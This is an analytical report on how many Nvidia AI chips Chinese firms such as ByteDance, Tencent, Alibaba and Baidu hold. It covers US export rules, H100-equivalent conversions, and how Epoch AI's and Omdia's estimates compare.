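# How many Nvidia AI chips Chinese technology companies hold: the published estimates and their evidence

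## What is being counted: the chips, the companies and the units

Nvidia, an American company, is the world's largest seller of AI chips, the processors that do the parallel arithmetic on which large AI models depend. These chips are also called accelerators or GPUs. Chinese technology companies have bought them in large numbers, but since October 2022 US export controls have limited which versions they can buy, and the permitted versions have changed over time. No public register shows how many chips each company holds, so analysts, journalists and researchers have published estimates. The estimates disagree, partly because they count different things.

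A single figure shows the difficulty. The research firm Omdia put ByteDance's purchases of Nvidia chips in 2024 at about 230,000. If every one of 230,000 chips were an H20, a model that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, together they would have the arithmetic power of about 34,400 H100s, the standard Nvidia chip of 2023. If every one were an H800, an earlier model for the same market, they would match 230,000 H100s. The same headline number can therefore describe two fleets that differ more than sixfold in computing power. ("Fleet" here means all the accelerators that a company owns on a given date.)

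### The companies

Four of the companies are hyperscalers, firms that run very large data centres. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and makes the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba, best known for online retail, also runs China's largest cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, a large games business and the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models.

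Alibaba and Baidu also have chip subsidiaries, T-Head and Kunlunxin. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that T-Head has sold roughly 470,000 chips to date and Kunlunxin roughly 200,000. A count of Nvidia chips leaves out this part of the computing power in China, though most of these domestic chips are weak compared with Nvidia's.

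High-Flyer is a quantitative hedge fund in Hangzhou that built its own computing clusters for trading research. In 2023 it founded the AI lab DeepSeek, and outsiders often count the two companies' chips together.

The remaining firms are startups. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells chatbot and video-generation apps as well as access to its models. StepFun, also in Shanghai, develops the Step models.

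### Which chips could lawfully go to China, and when

Chinese buyers could order Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, until October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to neighbouring chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links and almost the same arithmetic speed. The A800 was a version of the A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was a version of the newer H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400.

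A second rule, in October 2023, limited arithmetic speed itself and ended sales of both. Under this rule, a chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. One threshold was 2,400, according to *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, a personal page on arthurchiao.art that compiles chip specifications. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, scores 2,368. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, remarked in November 2023 on how exactly Nvidia had fitted its new designs to the limits.

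Nvidia shipped the H20 for longer than either of the other two China-specific chips. Epoch AI, a research group that models chip sales, dates the shipments from February 2024 to April 2025. That month, Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer export the H20 to Chinese customers, a change that cost it $5.5 billion (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*).

Nvidia sold few H20s after the chip's return. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that approved Chinese buyers could have the chip if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China in the previous quarter, and that Washington had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation. In the following quarter H20 sales came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. That is about 4,400 chips at the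 price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, roughly $11,400 each. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators banned H20 imports, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in its report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

The next chip was the H200, which belongs to the same Nvidia generation, Hopper, as the H100, H800 and H20, but which Nvidia did not slow down for China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on the same arithmetic measure and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, but Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, does not.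 Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

A licence to buy H200s does not mean that a company has received them, and few had reached the mainland when Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

The table compares these models. The speeds are for the version that fits into Nvidia's eight-chip server boards. Plug-in cards with the same name can be slower. The card version of the H800, for example, has about three quarters of the speed shown.

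| Chip | Lawful sale to China | Arithmetic speed (trillion dense 8-bit operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | H100e factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.315 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.315 |
| H100 | Restricted since October 2022 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1 |
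| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 1 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025; very few afterwards | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |
| H200 | Under licence from January 2026 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1 |

The last column gives the usual way of adding unlike chips together. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the arithmetic power of one H100. Epoch AI computes it from the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second:

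H100e = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of the H100)

For 100,000 H20s this gives 100,000 × 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 15,000 H100e. The same number of A800s is equivalent to about 31,500 H100e, and the same number of H800s to 100,000 H100e.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the dense figure in the table, because it assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications where the values are zero. The usual figure for the H20, 296, is already dense, so a conversion that divided it by 3,958 would make every H20 fleet look half as powerful as it is.

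### Why the H20 is better than its factor

H100e measures arithmetic speed, which limits how fast a model can be trained. Serving a model to users is usually limited by memory speed instead. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's stored values from memory but does only a little arithmetic on each. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

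A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. A model of 70 billion values, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. Reading all of it once takes about 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20. Computing one user's next token, at two operations per value, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100 and about half a millisecond on the H20. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, which the H20 does faster.

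Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by answering many users in the same pass through memory. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users per pass and the H100 at about 295. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and once the model is loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for this, compared with 26 on the H20. In their Institute for Progress report, Khan, Burga and colleagues write that an H100 running a 70-billion-value model has too little free memory to batch many requests together.

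SemiAnalysis estimated that one of the new China-specific chips serves language models over 20% faster than the H100, a margin close to the H20's 19% lead in memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for this work. Khan and colleagues say only that it is highly competitive on price for some serving workloads. Their narrower claim is safer because the H20's advantage shrinks or reverses when arithmetic limits speed, such as when a model reads a long prompt or an operator batches very many users.

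Which company ranks higher can therefore depend on the unit and on what the chips are used for. Suppose one company has 100,000 H20s and another has 20,000 H800s. The second company leads in H100e, by 20,000 to 15,000, and its fleet is better for training. The first has six times the total memory bandwidth and could probably serve far more users.

The measure also leaves out other differences between chips. An H800 counts as a full H100, although its links to other chips run at less than half the speed, which is a handicap when thousands of chips must exchange results during training. An H200 also counts as one H100, although Nvidia advertises that its larger and faster memory lets it serve some models up to twice as fast. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot, but a measure based on 8-bit performance does not reflect this. The omission matters for Chinese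 companies mainly because of Blackwell chips that they rent abroad or that smugglers bring into China.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* uses two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e, to illustrate how equal totals can hide differences in the ability to train models. One country has about 1.55 million chips, many of them recent and closely linked. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or built for serving, and ChinaTalk judges that it could not train the next generation of leading models. The author chose the mix of chips to sharpen the contrast, but the same problem arises when converting real Chinese chip counts, because China's lawful purchases since late 2023 have been largely H20s.

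### Purchases and stock

One year's purchases are a poor guide to a company's total holdings unless the earlier years' purchases are known too. For example, a hypothetical company that bought 60,000 A800s in 2023 and 100,000 H20s in 2024 would hold 160,000 chips at the end of 2024, with a combined power of about 33,900 H100e. More than half of that power would come from the A800s, although they were the smaller purchase. A news report that the company had "100,000 Nvidia chips" would match its 2024 purchases but understate its holdings by 60,000 chips.

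Adding up the chips from all years overstates the current stock, because some wear out or go out of use. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. By December 2026, an A100 from 2020 has reached the top of that range, and an A800 from early 2023 is well inside it. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its count of chips in China. The problem is still minor for H20s, because the oldest are less than three years old.

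### Orders, deliveries and installed chips

Companies order chips that they never receive, and in 2026 the gap became very wide. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understood that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to 100,000 H200s. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Counting the permitted number as chips held would overstate a company's H200s about tenfold.

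Delivery is a firmer basis for a count, but it also comes before use. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia records when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, which still has to ship the chips to the company that will run them. Installation then takes weeks or months. A count based on Nvidia's revenue at the end of a quarter will therefore include some chips that are not yet running, but it will exclude Nvidia's unsold stock.

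### Owning and renting

Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the lab that trains models on them. A hyperscaler's total therefore includes the chips it rents out, and a startup that rents all its chips counts as having none, however large its models. If Moonshot trains on servers that Alibaba owns, adding the chips Moonshot uses to Alibaba's total counts the same hardware twice.

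The rule matters most for offshore compute, meaning chips in data centres outside mainland China that a Chinese company owns or rents. Epoch AI's figure for China covers chips bought through official channels. Epoch AI reports smuggled chips separately and leaves out rented ones, including those that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds. ChinaTalk includes smuggled and remotely used chips in its total for China, so the two totals cannot be compared directly. Renting abroad has also let Chinese companies use chips they could not lawfully import. The law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this practice.

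## Counting from Nvidia's revenue: how many chips were officially sold to China

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells to Chinese customers, but it reports its revenue every quarter and has sometimes disclosed how much came from China or from the H20. Dividing that revenue by a price per chip gives an approximate number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales model sets out a detailed version of this calculation for official sales.

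### What Nvidia has disclosed

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in late January 2025, according to its annual report. This was about 13% of the company's total revenue. The figure covers all Nvidia products sold there, including gaming cards and networking equipment. The H20 was the main AI chip among them, but Nvidia did not disclose H20 revenue for the year.

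Nvidia gave a figure for the quarter from February to April 2025 because the US government ended H20 exports partway through. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s by then and could not ship another $2.5 billion. At $11,400 each, the average price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, that is about 404,000 chips delivered and 219,000 undelivered. Counting orders instead of deliveries that April would have put the total for Chinese buyers at about 623,000.

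Nvidia also wrote off $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and commitments to suppliers. This was less than the $5.5 billion it had warned of, because it could reuse some materials. The write-off doesn't indicate the number of chips, because it reflects Nvidia's costs rather than its selling prices and includes parts that never became finished H20s.

Official sales then almost stopped. In the quarter to July 2025 Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China. It reported about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer elsewhere, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners model puts the figure at roughly $500 million. H20 sales in the quarter to October were $50 million. Nvidia had US licences for the H200 by January 2026, but Epoch AI found that Nvidia had shipped none to China by the end of that quarter.

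EconoTimes (2026), in an article on US export records, reports that American officials approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but their records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Few H200s had reached China when Nvidia halted shipments in November 2026, so nearly all the Nvidia chips officially sold there date from before May 2025.

### From revenue to a number of chips

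Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's worldwide revenue, not its revenue from China. Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and "compute", which comes mostly from AI chips and servers. In fiscal 2025 compute brought in $102.3 billion. A small part of this came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of compute revenue as hardware.

The researchers then divide the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently publish this split, so they reconstruct it from what its executives say when they present quarterly results. Finally, they divide each model's revenue by an average price:

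chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share ÷ average price

They put the H20's share at about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. Two disclosures support this figure. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, though using this number means assuming that China's share of AI chip sales was the same as its share of everything Nvidia sold. The $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025 was about 13% of that quarter's compute revenue, which is direct evidence but covers only one quarter.

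The price comes from press reports. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per H20 in February 2024, and TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported $12,000 that July. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024, with a midpoint of about $12,200, and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025.

With these inputs, and without the small deduction for software and cloud services, the H20 estimate can be worked out by hand:

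- Fiscal 2025: $102.3 billion × 13% = $13.3 billion, and $13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 = 1.09 million chips.
- February to April 2025: $4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 = 0.40 million chips.

The total, 1.49 million, is almost exactly the 1,495,352 that ChinaTalk took from Epoch AI's data in April 2026.

Nvidia's reported China revenue limits how much too low this estimate could be. If H20s cost $12,200 each and accounted for all $17.1 billion of that revenue in fiscal 2025, Chinese buyers would have received 1.40 million that year and a total of 1.81 million by April 2025. The true number should be lower because some of that revenue, about $3.8 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions, came from other products.

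Each percentage point of H20 share in fiscal 2025 changes the result by about 84,000 chips. Price matters more, since the calculation gives 1.24 million H20s at the top of both price ranges and 1.79 million at the bottom.

### How the uncertainty is calculated

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines these uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. One run might use a hardware share of 97%, an H20 share of 13% and a price of $11,000, which gives 1.17 million H20s for fiscal 2025. Another might use the same hardware share with an H20 share of 12% and a price of $14,000, which gives 0.85 million. The median result is the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% confidence interval.

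Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that Nvidia sold 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024, with an interval from 251,000 to 424,000. It warns that most of its intervals span roughly a factor of two and that readers should not treat the unrounded figures as precise.

Adding up the low ends for all quarters gives 1.18 million H20s, and adding up the high ends gives 1.89 million. This is a cautious range for the total. The main uncertainty is the price, and someone who misjudged it in one quarter probably misjudged it in the next. If the errors in different quarters were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would be much narrower.

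### The totals by chip

ChinaTalk lists the following official purchases, drawn from Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | Chips sold to China | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 14% |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 9% |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 26% |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 51% |
| Total | 1,931,000 | 441,000 | 100% |

H20s make up 77% of the chips but only half of the arithmetic power, while H800s make up 6% of the chips and supply a quarter of the power. Spending is also an unreliable guide to arithmetic power. H20s cost about $12,000 each, so Chinese buyers paid $80,000 per H100e for them, compared with only about $30,000 per H100e for H800s.

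Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives Epoch AI's estimates by calendar quarter, which add up to about 963,000 H20s in 2024 and 533,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes some chips dated after exports stopped in April. One reason is that Epoch AI spreads the sales in each of Nvidia's fiscal quarters evenly over the calendar, which dates some deliveries too late. The other reason is that it counts all H20s as sales to China, including the 44,000 to 57,000 (3% to 4% of the total) sold to a customer outside China.

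### The doubtful A100 count

The evidence for the older chips is weaker. Nvidia has not published revenue for the A800 or H800, so Epoch AI estimates how many were sold from China's share of data-centre sales while they were on the market, about 19%. The price of the H800 is also uncertain. Reuters reported about $280,000 for a server with eight of them, or about $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip.

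Chinese purchases of the A100 are even harder to count, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, with no separate product name for China. Epoch AI says Chinese customers likely bought between 10% and 20% of A100s before the controls of October 2022. Its quarterly estimates show about 589,000 A100s sold worldwide in the first nine months of that year, so this share would be between 59,000 and 118,000 chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 198,000 is about a third of that worldwide total. ChinaTalk says its figure covers the whole period from the chip's release in 2020, but it attributes the figure to Epoch AI, whose Nvidia data begin in 2022.

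The two national totals probably differ because of the A100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all official Nvidia chips in China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, about 41,000 less than the sum of ChinaTalk's figures. The middle of Epoch AI's range, 15% of the 589,000 A100s, is 88,000 chips, or 28,000 H100e. Replacing ChinaTalk's A100 figure with this one lowers the national total to 406,000 H100e, 6,000 above Epoch AI's median, and the number of chips to about 1.82 million.

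400,000 H100e is therefore the better figure for the period since 2022. It leaves out A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2020 and 2021. The omission is probably small for the country as a whole, but it could matter a lot for a company that built its cluster in those years.

### Checks against other counts

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. For the same chips, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too many and 15% too few. Errors of that size in the H20 count would amount to 110,000 to 220,000 chips, well within the range above. But because Huang's figures exclude China, they don't test the H20's price or its share of revenue, the two inputs that matter most here.

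Other estimates for 2024 agree with Epoch AI's. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that China legally received roughly one million Nvidia chips that year. They describe most of these as H800s and H20s, but H800 exports had ended in October 2023, so nearly all must have been H20s. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated about one million H20s for 2024, worth over $12 billion. These estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI cites the Reuters report among its evidence for the H20's price.

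IDC, a market research firm, counted roughly 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is about four times Epoch AI's figure of 533,000. At the H20's price, 2.2 million chips would have cost about $25 billion, far more than the H20 sales Nvidia disclosed for 2025.

The gap probably exists because IDC counted a wider range of products than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and counts sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, as zero. IDC may also have counted chips that entered China unofficially. A delay between import and installation cannot explain the gap, because even if server makers had stored every H20 from 2024 and shipped them all in 2025, the total would have been only about 1.5 million.

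If cheaper cards account for most of the difference, both counts could be roughly right. China would then hold many more Nvidia cards than Epoch AI's total, but not proportionally more computing power. IDC's 2.2 million cards should not all be counted as H20s, and especially not as H100s.

### Changes since April 2026

Epoch AI launched its chip owners data on 6 April 2026. Its *Changelog* (2026) records two changes later that month. The first removed about 1 million H100e that the model had counted twice, once for Oracle and once for unnamed owners. The second added smuggled chips as a separate category. Neither changed the estimate of official sales to China.

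In October 2026 Epoch AI released a different kind of estimate, based on customs records and figures for domestic production. Drawing on this estimate, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%.

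The October estimate counts chips by where they ended up, while the April estimate counts them by owner and excludes smuggled chips. Both also include Chinese chips, so the higher share does not mean that official Nvidia purchases had doubled. Epoch AI says Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper.

Nvidia's deliveries in 2026 add little to the number of official chips but more to their total computing power. Every 10,000 H200s add 10,000 H100e, or 2.5% of the 400,000 H100e. Adding as much with H20s would take about 67,000 chips.

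### A ceiling for all buyers, but no figure for any one company

The national total is most useful for checking claims about individual companies. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the startups cannot together have bought more chips through official channels than Nvidia sold to China. The high ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals for 2024 add up to 1.25 million H20s. If press reports credited four companies with 400,000 each that year, or 1.6 million in total, some of the reports would have to be wrong or include orders that Nvidia never filled.

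The companies' real combined share must also be below the national total, because Epoch AI counts all buyers based in mainland China together. The total covers all chips purchased, including any that owners have since retired.

The limit applies only to the official sales that Epoch AI tracks. A company may exceed its share of those sales by using older A100s, cheaper Nvidia cards, smuggled chips or chips in data centres abroad. Epoch AI considers it plausible that buyers in China obtained more computing power from smuggled chips than from official purchases in 2024 and 2025.

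The $17.1 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for China in fiscal 2025 is based on where customers were billed, which may not be where the chips run, so it does not show how much Chinese companies bought. If a Chinese company had chips for a data centre in Malaysia billed to a subsidiary in Singapore, the purchase would not be counted under China. Chips billed to a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary would be counted there, even though no Chinese company owned them.

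Many of Nvidia's sales go through server makers, so its immediate customer is often not the final owner. According to Epoch AI, companies headquartered in Taiwan, for example, accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its most recent fiscal year, but Nvidia estimated that 76% of their data-centre purchases were for customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia bases such estimates on order information that outsiders lack, and it has not published a similar breakdown for Chinese companies.

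For the large American companies, Epoch AI has enough other evidence to try to divide Nvidia's sales by customer. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each company's share, and for Microsoft and Meta, Epoch AI can compare the result with the company's reported capital expenditure. Epoch AI leaves a similar breakdown for China to future work. Nvidia's revenue would be the same whether ByteDance had bought 200,000 H20s in 2024 or 500,000, as long as other Chinese buyers made up the difference.

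## Analysts' estimates of purchases by company

Market researchers and stockbrokers have estimated how much of Nvidia's Chinese sales went to each buyer. The best-known figures come from Omdia, a technology research firm, which estimated in December 2024 that ByteDance and Tencent had each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year. Tim Bradshaw and Stephen Morris reported the estimate in the Financial Times, and the NZ Herald reprinted their article.

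The same list estimates that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, also gave a figure of about 200,000 for Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla. ByteDance and Tencent therefore seemed to be tied as Nvidia's second-largest customers, slightly ahead of Meta.

These estimates cover purchases in a single year, so they leave out the A100s, A800s and H800s that the companies already had. Omdia also released them before the year ended. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about a third of its 2024 H20s in the last quarter, so Omdia must have projected some of those sales. Bradshaw and Morris wrote that the American companies "bought" their chips and that the Chinese companies "ordered" theirs, but did not say whether the distinction was deliberate.

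### How Omdia builds its figures

Omdia bases its estimates on companies' disclosed capital spending, server shipment data, and supply chain information. Presumably capital spending limits what a company could have bought, while the other two help show how many servers it received and which chips they contained. Omdia has not published how it combines these inputs, who its contacts are, or how large an error to expect.

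The method probably works less well for ByteDance than for Microsoft or Meta. ByteDance is private and does not publish regular accounts, so one of the three inputs is largely missing. Omdia's figures for the Chinese companies also look coarser, because it gave both the same round number but gave the American companies' purchases to the nearest thousand.

Outsiders can partly check the American figures. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta for 9.3%, a ratio of about 2.0 to 1. Omdia's chip counts give a similar ratio of 2.2 to 1. Meta's stated plans match Omdia's count less closely. In January 2024 the company said it intended to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia later estimated it had bought. Meta did not confirm whether it carried out the plan, and it may have bought some Blackwell chips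 instead.

The main check on the estimates for Chinese companies is the national total. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Nvidia lawfully delivered roughly one million chips to China in 2024. ByteDance and Tencent would together have taken 460,000, or about 46%, which is a believable share for two of the country's largest buyers. But the check is loose, because they could have bought 300,000 each and still left 400,000 for everyone else.

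### Computing power reverses the ranking

Omdia's figure for the Chinese companies covers Hopper chips "including the H20 model". Nearly all of them were probably H20s, since H800 exports had already ended. If so, each company's 230,000 chips would equal about 34,400 H100 equivalents (H100e). Meta could buy full-speed Hopper chips, so its 224,000 chips equaled 224,000 H100e, about six and a half times as much.

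The exact mix of chips hardly affects this result. To match Meta, ByteDance would have needed about 223,000 full-speed chips and only 7,000 H20s. But according to ChinaTalk's figures, which come from Epoch AI, a total of 116,000 H800s were ever sold to China.

Omdia has not fully settled the mix of chips. In *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited*, its July 2025 announcement of a client report, it wrote that Chinese companies had stockpiled both H800s and H20s during 2024 and early 2025. Lawful sales of the H800 had ended before then. The wording may be loose, or some H800s may have arrived late or through resellers.

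For serving models to users, the original ranking is easier to defend, because 230,000 H20s have a combined memory bandwidth of about 920,000 terabytes per second, compared with 750,000 for 224,000 H100s. Meta's total would be higher if more than about half of its chips were H200s, which have faster memory.

### How news outlets changed the number

Much of the confusion came from the word "Hopper", which covers both the H200 and the much slower H20. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) described the chips on Omdia's list as top-of-the-line and did not mention the H20. *ByteDance and Tencent Lead NVIDIA GPU Purchases in 2024* (TMTPost, 2024) reported that each company had obtained about 230,000 H100s and H200s. A reader relying on that report would count about 230,000 H100e for each company, nearly seven times the total if the chips were H20s.

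Other outlets reported different mixes of chips. TechPowerUp described ByteDance's chips as H800s, plus H100s from third parties, while heise online reported in *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* that the Chinese companies bought H800s and H20s.

TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips* did mention the H20, but inferred from chip counts that Tencent and ByteDance had "seriously outspent" Google, Meta and Amazon. Estimated prices suggest the opposite. At Epoch AI's midpoint of $12,200 per H20, 230,000 chips would have cost about $2.8 billion. At the $30,000 that heise online assumed for a full-speed chip, Meta would have spent $6.7 billion and Google $5.1 billion.

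The same thing had happened a year earlier, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presented the 50,000 H800s that Omdia listed Tencent as buying in 2023 as H100s. That mistake did not affect estimates of Tencent's computing power, because the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. The headline was more misleading, since it could lead readers to think the customer figures covered only one quarter. But the nine largest figures add up to 595,000, more than the "nearly half a million" A100s and H100s that Omdia estimated for the whole quarter.

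### Alibaba and Baidu

Omdia's list for 2023 is also the best public source on Alibaba and Baidu. Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023) reported 50,000 H800s for Tencent, 30,000 for Baidu and 25,000 for Alibaba. The Information showed Omdia's chart to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked "directionally accurate". Their assessment supports the general order of the buyers more than any particular number.

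These older purchases add a lot of computing power. Tencent's 50,000 H800s are worth 50,000 H100e, more than the 34,400 H100e it would have gained from 230,000 H20s a year later. Omdia's figures for the two years total 280,000 chips, or about 84,400 H100e. This is only part of Tencent's fleet because it excludes A100s, A800s and everything bought in 2025.

However, Omdia's 2023 figures fit poorly with Epoch AI's model. If both were right, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba together bought 105,000 of the 116,000 H800s sold to China, leaving 11,000 for ByteDance, DeepSeek and all other buyers. Yet in June 2023 JW Insights' *Chinese tech giant ByteDance places over $1 billion GPU orders with NVIDIA* relayed a report that ByteDance alone had received or was awaiting 100,000 A100s and H800s. Either Omdia's numbers are too high, perhaps because they include some A800s, or Epoch AI's H800 total is too low.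 Epoch AI inferred that total from China's share of Nvidia's sales, so it is too uncertain to establish which figure is wrong.

The evidence on Alibaba and Baidu for 2024 is indirect. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein wrote in *China AI* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu accounted for more than 80% of Chinese demand for the H20 that year (Lin, Rasgon and Zhu, 2025). If Nvidia sold one million H20s, the four companies took at least 800,000. Subtracting Omdia's estimate of 460,000 for ByteDance and Tencent leaves at least 340,000 for Alibaba and Baidu together.

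That remainder is hard to reconcile with Omdia's other numbers. Omdia estimated that Nvidia's 12 largest customers received over two million Hopper chips in 2024, according to a Register article reposted as *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*. The seven companies or groups named so far account for about 1.73 million of them, and Omdia's figure of 125,000 for Oracle brings the total to 1.86 million. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, added about 197,000 that year and was probably among the 12 too. Another 340,000 for Alibaba and Baidu would bring the total to about 2.4 million, which is well above what "over two million" suggests.

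Alibaba and Baidu may have bought fewer chips than the subtraction suggests, or ByteDance and Tencent may have bought more than Omdia thought. Bernstein may also have included orders that Nvidia had not filled, since its analysts wrote of demand. The 340,000 figure is therefore too rough to split between the two companies.

### Brokers' and business media's figures

Some brokers' estimates differ from Omdia's by far more. Boughedda (2024) reported in April that the investment bank Jefferies had heard from industry contacts that ByteDance had raised its H20 order from 150,000 to 300,000 chips, and Tencent from 8,000 to 12,000. Omdia's year-end figure for ByteDance is about a quarter below the larger order, which partial delivery could explain. Its figure for Tencent is 19 times the larger order. Tencent may have ordered far more later in the year, but Jefferies, Omdia or both may also have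 had poor information.

Jefferies' note also used a doubtful conversion, putting the H20's computing power at 7% of the H800's. The correct figure is 15%. The note probably compared the H20's dense speed with the H800's sparse speed.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would receive less than 4% of the world's high-end AI servers in 2024, down from about 6.3% in 2023, according to TechPowerUp. Omdia, however, estimated that ByteDance and Tencent alone received over a fifth of the Hoppers that went to the 12 largest customers. TrendForce used a wider measure, which included servers with AMD chips and with chips that cloud companies design themselves, and made its forecast before Nvidia began shipping the H20.

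Business media have also reported chip holdings and orders. In 2023, TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* relayed a report that ByteDance had at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and had ordered 70,000 A800s. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported a joint request for about one million H20s. Nvidia had not filled the request when exports stopped in April 2025. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reported that the two companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

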